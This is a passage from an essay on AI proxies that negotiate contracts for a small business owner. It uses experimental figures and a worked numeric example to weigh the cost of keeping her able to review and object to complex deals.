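All of this takes time. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents with an active user made 5.0 offers on average and agents working alone made 2.9, and each consultation added a further step. Simulated users answer at once, but the lamp maker may not reply until she leaves her workshop in the evening. Meanwhile, the chain could buy from another supplier whose proxy can accept immediately.

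Suppose the 400-clause agreement would leave her $7,940 better off. Her proxy could instead propose a 12-clause version that it can explain to her. This version would be worth $5,000 to her because it leaves out the steel formula and several other useful trades. If waiting for her answer creates a 10% chance that the chain goes elsewhere, the simpler deal is worth $4,500 to her on average. Keeping the ability to object would then cost her $3,440, not counting her time.

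She might recover some of that, because a chain that knows she refuses terms she doesn't understand has a reason to offer simpler ones, and some clauses are complicated mainly because nobody on the other side was expected to read them. But in some contracts the gain comes from how hundreds of terms fit together, and no short explanation can give her a useful say over all of them. She can turn such a contract down, or accept it and leave those terms to the proxy's judgment.
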